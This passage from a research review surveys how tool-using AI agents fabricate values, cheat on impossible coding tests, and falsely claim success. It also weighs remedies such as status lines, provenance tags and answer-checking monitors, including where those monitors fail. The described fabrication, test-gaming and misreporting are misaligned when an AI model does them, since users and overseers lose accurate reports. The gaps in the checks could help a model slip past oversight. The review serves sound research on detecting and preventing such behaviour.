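Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use tools without citations, and it answered 70.9% of questions correctly. Fine-tuning with citations raised accuracy to 73.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 78.2%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also made about 30% fewer tool calls than the first model. Without R_trace, the part of the reward that strictly checks citations, accuracy was 74.6%, so this check seems to have helped the model answer correctly, at least in this one comparison. But another language model judged whether the evidence supported each sentence, so some bad citations may have passed.

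Yu and colleagues point out that a valid citation doesn't prove that the model used the evidence, since it may already have known the answer. Researchers can test this by removing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes, as Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did in *Did the Model Use That?* They counted a piece of information as influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to, but gave that answer at most once in four attempts when the information was removed. They then checked whether the model credited the information when, and only when, it had made a difference.

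Eleven frontier models scored only 0.50 to 0.66, where chance is 0.50, at reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. Most of them rarely said so when a suggestion had changed their answer. For tool outputs, fine-tuning on the measured influence of four types of information raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.72 to 0.84. Fine-tuning on user suggestions alone lowered it to 0.53, because the model had learned to attribute its answers either to the user or to no source. Tags that a model writes itself can therefore be wrong even after training meant to make them accurate.

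However, an agent doesn't need this kind of self-knowledge to report a tool result honestly. If it had already expected $3,917.45, the lookup made no difference to its answer, but "the lookup returned $3,917.45" is still true, and the harness's record is enough to confirm this.

### What a correct tag leaves open

Even a perfect tag shows only that a particular call returned a value. The bank's system might be wrong. A call made at 09:14 might also return yesterday's balance, so a useful tag should include the date of the data as well as the time of the call. The available balance may include an overdraft that the user doesn't think of as their money. Basu and Solatorio both say that their methods check whether an answer matches its source, not whether it is true.

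Still, a user who can see the account, field and date is more likely to notice such problems than one who sees only a number. People may read a verification mark as a guarantee of the whole answer. A mark that reads "matches the bank's reply of 09:14" would be less likely to mislead them than a plain tick.

### Which explanations predict that tags will help

If agents misreport values because they lose track of where the values came from, source tags that the model can read should reduce the errors even when nobody checks the answer. The tags should help most after compaction, when the role marker is gone.

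If the model's own answer outweighs the tool's, readable tags should help little. In the 491 case, the two numbers were still separate inside the network, and a label on 492 would not have made it more plausible. Inserting the value by reference would help more, if the model used the reference, because it would then choose a field instead of a number.

If agents fill gaps left by failed calls, requiring a tag on every value should expose invented ones, and a blank would appear where a value was due to be inserted. Neither method would help when a partial result looks complete, because its values would have valid tags. If training rewards reports that look complete, a model may also learn to add convincing tags, unless the grader compares them with the record, as Yu and colleagues' reward does.

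Researchers could test these predictions by giving an agent tool results that contradict its expectations and tagging every value with its source in some runs. No run would include an outside check. If the agent replaced tool results with its own expectations less often in the tagged runs, that would favour the view that agents lose track of sources. Since any label might draw the model's attention to a value, other runs should use labels of the same length that reveal nothing about the source, such as row numbers. If those worked just as well, the tags would be helping the model find the value rather than track its source.

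## Making agents declare failures and checking their answers

A provenance tag needs a value to attach to, so an agent can't use one to tell the user that the stock database is down. Sethi and colleagues found that a small addition to the prompt can provide another way. It required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering.

### A line that declares success or failure

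The instruction told the model to choose FAILED whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value, giving as examples an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text. Sethi and colleagues added it to their operator-style prompt without removing anything. They also tried two instructions that only told the model to check the result. The table compares each version with the original prompt on the same 688 items.

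| Change to the prompt | Dishonest responses | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | | |
| Status line added | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |
| "Check the result" replaces "rely on the result" | 4.5% | 73 | 7 |
| "Check the result" added | 6.5% | 67 | 15 |

Sethi and colleagues argue that the status line works best because it names an alternative to answering. Under the other two instructions, a model that detects an unusable result still has to answer.

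This is plausible, but other features of the status line could also explain its effect. Its examples cover most of the failures in the test, so they show the model what to look for. The model also has to state whether the call failed before it answers, and once it has written FAILED, an invented balance would be an odd continuation. Testing a status line without the examples, and another placed after the answer, would show how much each feature matters.

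Picking the best of several prompts can exaggerate its effect, since some of its success may be luck. Sethi and colleagues guarded against this by testing five prompts on eight of their 16 domains and running only the best one on the other eight. The 0.87% rate of dishonest responses combines both sets of domains. It represents only six responses, so even if all six came from the second set, and that set contained half the items, the rate there would be about 1.7%.

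The same text helped less in the prompts of agent frameworks than in the researchers' own prompt, where it reduced the dishonest rate by 94%. The rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI on the held-out domains, from 13.4% to 3.6% for LlamaIndex, and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents, which are reductions of 52% to 78%.

Software can read the status line too. When the model wrote FAILED, it also reported the failure honestly in at least 99.7% of cases, whereas 46–49% of the responses that omitted the line were fabrications. A harness could therefore hold back any answer without the line. However, these figures don't show how accurate the status line would be in ordinary use, because every payload in the test was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score.

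Even rare false alarms could matter a good deal. Suppose a tool fails without warning in 100 of 10,000 calls. The status line prevented about 18 dishonest reports per 100 such failures, so it would prevent about 18 here. If the model also wrote FAILED for 0.2% of the 9,900 good results, users would lose about 20 good answers. A lost answer usually does less harm than a false one, but operators should measure the false alarm rate before they rely on the status line.

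### When agents ignore a way out

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested a similar idea on programming tasks. They altered the tests to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Although the prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks and o3 on 49%. When agents could also end the run by submitting a set phrase that asked for human intervention, the rates fell to 9% and 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. A specific phrase evidently worked better on the two OpenAI models than a general instruction to stop, but submitting it also ended the run, which left fewer attempts in which to cheat.

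A written policy against cheating may help more than a way to report problems. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gomez tested the two separately on eight models. Agents cheated in 23.6% of runs with neither, 15.0% with only a way to report problems, 9.7% with only the policy, and 5.3% with both.

Agents sometimes don't report failure even when they have a way to. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, along with a "quit" action for reporting this. Three of the tasks had missing data, and every model made up data in all three. In one case, Claude 4.6 Sonnet opened a file with nine column headings and no rows. It reported 2,400 rows of sensor readings and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file.

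Removing the wording that pressed agents to finish reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the agents made up data just as often. The status line may have worked better because Sethi and colleagues' format requires an agent to choose between OK and FAILED, while an agent can finish a research task without ever considering whether to quit.

Adding text to a prompt can also replace one false report with another. When Singh added a reminder to protect privacy and data security, the share of responses that attributed a failed lookup to an invented policy rose from 1 of 396 to 15 of 380. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. A status line doesn't prevent false explanations, since Sethi and colleagues saw them in responses that had correctly given the status as FAILED.

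### Comparing the answer with what the tools returned

A status line relies on the agent's own judgement. Kaynar and colleagues instead added a monitor based on a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could advise the agent up to five times per run, for example to stop repeating a call that would never work. It then put the final answer through a series of checks:

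1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. It does this before rejecting anything under the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any output.
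4. For the remaining cases, a model checks whether the answer has drifted to a different question from the one in the task.

After a rejection, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its answer once.

Suppose an agent has to report the total number of pumps in three warehouses, which hold 1,187, 402 and 615. The correct total, 2,204, appears in no tool output, but recalculating it from the tool outputs confirms it. An invented total of 1,450 would fail this check. If the database returns only the first two warehouses, however, the agent will report 1,589, and the recalculation will also give 1,589, so the check will miss the error.

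The table shows results for the monitor and two other changes that Kaynar and colleagues tested. Each row covers 2,100 runs with a fault.

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated after partial results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32% |
| "Code-only" monitor, without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 41% |
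| Honesty instruction in the prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% | 40% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 28.9% | 52% |

The full monitor led to about 225 more correct answers and 136 fewer fabrications. The weakest agent, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 19% correct to 39%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its accuracy also fell by 5.7 points. Its accuracy may have fallen because the recalculation misread some tasks, such as those that required a converted total, and rejected correct answers.

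Kaynar and colleagues didn't test the advice without the final checks, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Advice from a stronger model could account for many of the extra correct answers. It also accounts for most of the added model calls. The monitor made 6.4 calls per run on average, while the agent took 11 steps. The final checks need at most one call.

The monitor did little about partial results. Going by the published percentages, it cut fabrication by about half after the other eight faults, from 13.5% to 6.9%, but by only a sixth after partial results. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial results, because it responds only to errors and a shortened table doesn't produce one.

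The first check also has gaps. It rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the tools' outputs, so an answer with one real figure and several invented ones would pass. An invented number may also match one in the outputs by chance. If the outputs contain 200 different three-digit numbers, an invented three-digit number has a 22% chance (200 in 900) of matching one of them, assuming all three-digit numbers are equally likely. With four-digit numbers, the chance is about 2%.

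Stricter matching would reject more answers that give the right value in a different form, a known weakness of the rule-based program in Soni's benchmark. In 8.4% of all judgements, the benchmark's two model graders agreed with each other and overruled the program.

### Why a model's opinion is a poor check

An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were right. The rest were presumably honest reports of failure, which it should also have let through.

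Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model was judging whether answers were correct without being able to verify them. The record showed that a tool had failed and that the agent had then given a confident answer, but it can look like that whether the agent invented a figure or found it by another route.

Giving model graders more information doesn't necessarily help. Advani gave them the full specification of each task, including requirements the agent had never seen, and they were still poor at telling false successes from real ones. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the agent's last message did better. Given a random false success and a random real one from tasks it hadn't seen in training, it picked out the false one about 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best model grader. But its score fell to 70% or less when Advani trained it on airline tasks and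 tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. The classifier learns how agents tend to word false claims and doesn't check whether a claim is true.

Advani also reports that the classifier caught 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best model grader. This comparison is unfair to the grader because nearly half the runs in the grader's test were false successes. Flagging a tenth of those runs could have caught at most 21% of the false successes.

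Models check answers better when the question is narrower. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models that check legal citations. The improved prompt included instructions to confirm that any quoted words appeared on the cited page and that the page supported the specific claim. Across models, this prompt raised the share of hard-to-spot bad citations they caught by 10–28 percentage points on one dataset and 7–36 on another. Similarly, when Kaynar and colleagues graded their own results, two models agreed on 67% of runs when classifying the agent's behaviour, but on 94% when comparing its answer with the known correct one.

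### Asking for honesty and removing the reasoning

The honesty instruction told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. It worked mainly when the tool had returned an explicit error. After a denied permission, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. It didn't help with partial results. An agent that reads "permission denied" and gives a figure anyway already has the information it needs to follow the instruction, whereas an agent that overlooks missing rows has no reason to apply it.

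When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose by 8.3 points. It rose for every model and after every type of fault. The overall share of correct answers hardly changed, so the extra fabrications replaced admissions of failure. Written reasoning therefore helped these agents recognise or admit that they had no answer.

More reasoning isn't always better. In Advani's customer-service tests, Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success in a larger share of its failures than any other model. Its reasoning in those runs was unusually long, and it tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. This comparison is between different models, so Kaynar and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the effect of reasoning. The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps only when the agent uses it to examine the tool's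 reply.

### Quoting the result before disagreeing with it

A status line can't help when the tool returns a usable value but the model reports its own instead. In the 491 case, the model could truthfully have written "retrieval_status: OK" above its false report. The monitor's first check would catch the error, as long as 491 appeared in no other tool output.

Another option is to make the agent quote the result before commenting on it, as in "The tool returned 492, but my calculation gives 491." The user would then see both numbers. Software could also compare the quotation with the tool's output character by character, which is much easier than interpreting a paraphrase.

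The closest evidence comes from models answering questions about documents. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, had models build their answers from sentences copied out of a passage. With DeepSeek-V3, the average faithfulness score was 91 out of 100 for copied answers and 75 for ordinary answers with citations. This comparison favors copying, because a copied sentence nearly always counts as supported by the passage it came from.

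Long and colleagues then used 365 examples to train models to prefer such answers. When passages contradicted common knowledge, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 92.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best method that needed no training. But the preferred response in the training examples also gave the correct answer, while other copied responses gave wrong ones, so the examples taught models to prefer correct answers as well as to quote.

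In *REFACT*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to restate facts from a text while reasoning. On simple questions where the text contradicted a well-known fact, Qwen3-8B gave the remembered fact in 13.1% of answers, down from 20.8%. Restating the source seems to help, but it doesn't eliminate the error.

Neither experiment used tools or required models to quote anything before disagreeing. A quotation can also be false, just as a report can, since the false statement in the 491 case was itself about what the tool had returned. Unless software checks the quotation, it might only make the mistake more convincing.

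### What the remedies imply about the causes

The status line worked, which supports the view that agents fill gaps left by failed tools. A model that had lost track of sources and believed its invented balance came from the bank would presumably have written OK. The result doesn't show whether a model's own answer can outweigh a good tool output, because the accounts were fictional and no call returned a usable value.

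It also doesn't separate gap-filling from a trained preference for reports that look complete. Both explanations predict that a FAILED line would help, because it completes the required format. The agents that Yang, Liu and Xu tested kept making up data after the prompt no longer pressured them to finish, which suggests that the prompt alone doesn't cause the habit. Training is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment didn't compare differently trained models.

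Value checks reveal less about causes, because they catch unsupported numbers regardless of how they arose. The errors they miss reveal more. Based on the published percentages, partial results accounted for about 34% of fabrications without the monitor and 46% with it. Many of these agents had probably calculated correctly from incomplete data, so remembering sources better or trusting the tool more would not have helped them.

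Changing what the model reads may work better for these errors. Sethi and colleagues suggest that software should turn unannounced failures into announced ones before the model reads them. Code can easily recognise a null value or "[REDACTED]" and change the status to "error". Kaynar and colleagues' payload experiment supports this, since agents fabricated less than half as often after an explicit message as after a partial result. But the software must be able to detect that something is missing. If it shortened a table itself, it can add a note with the number of rows it removed. If the database left rows out without notice, the software would need an independent count of the rows.
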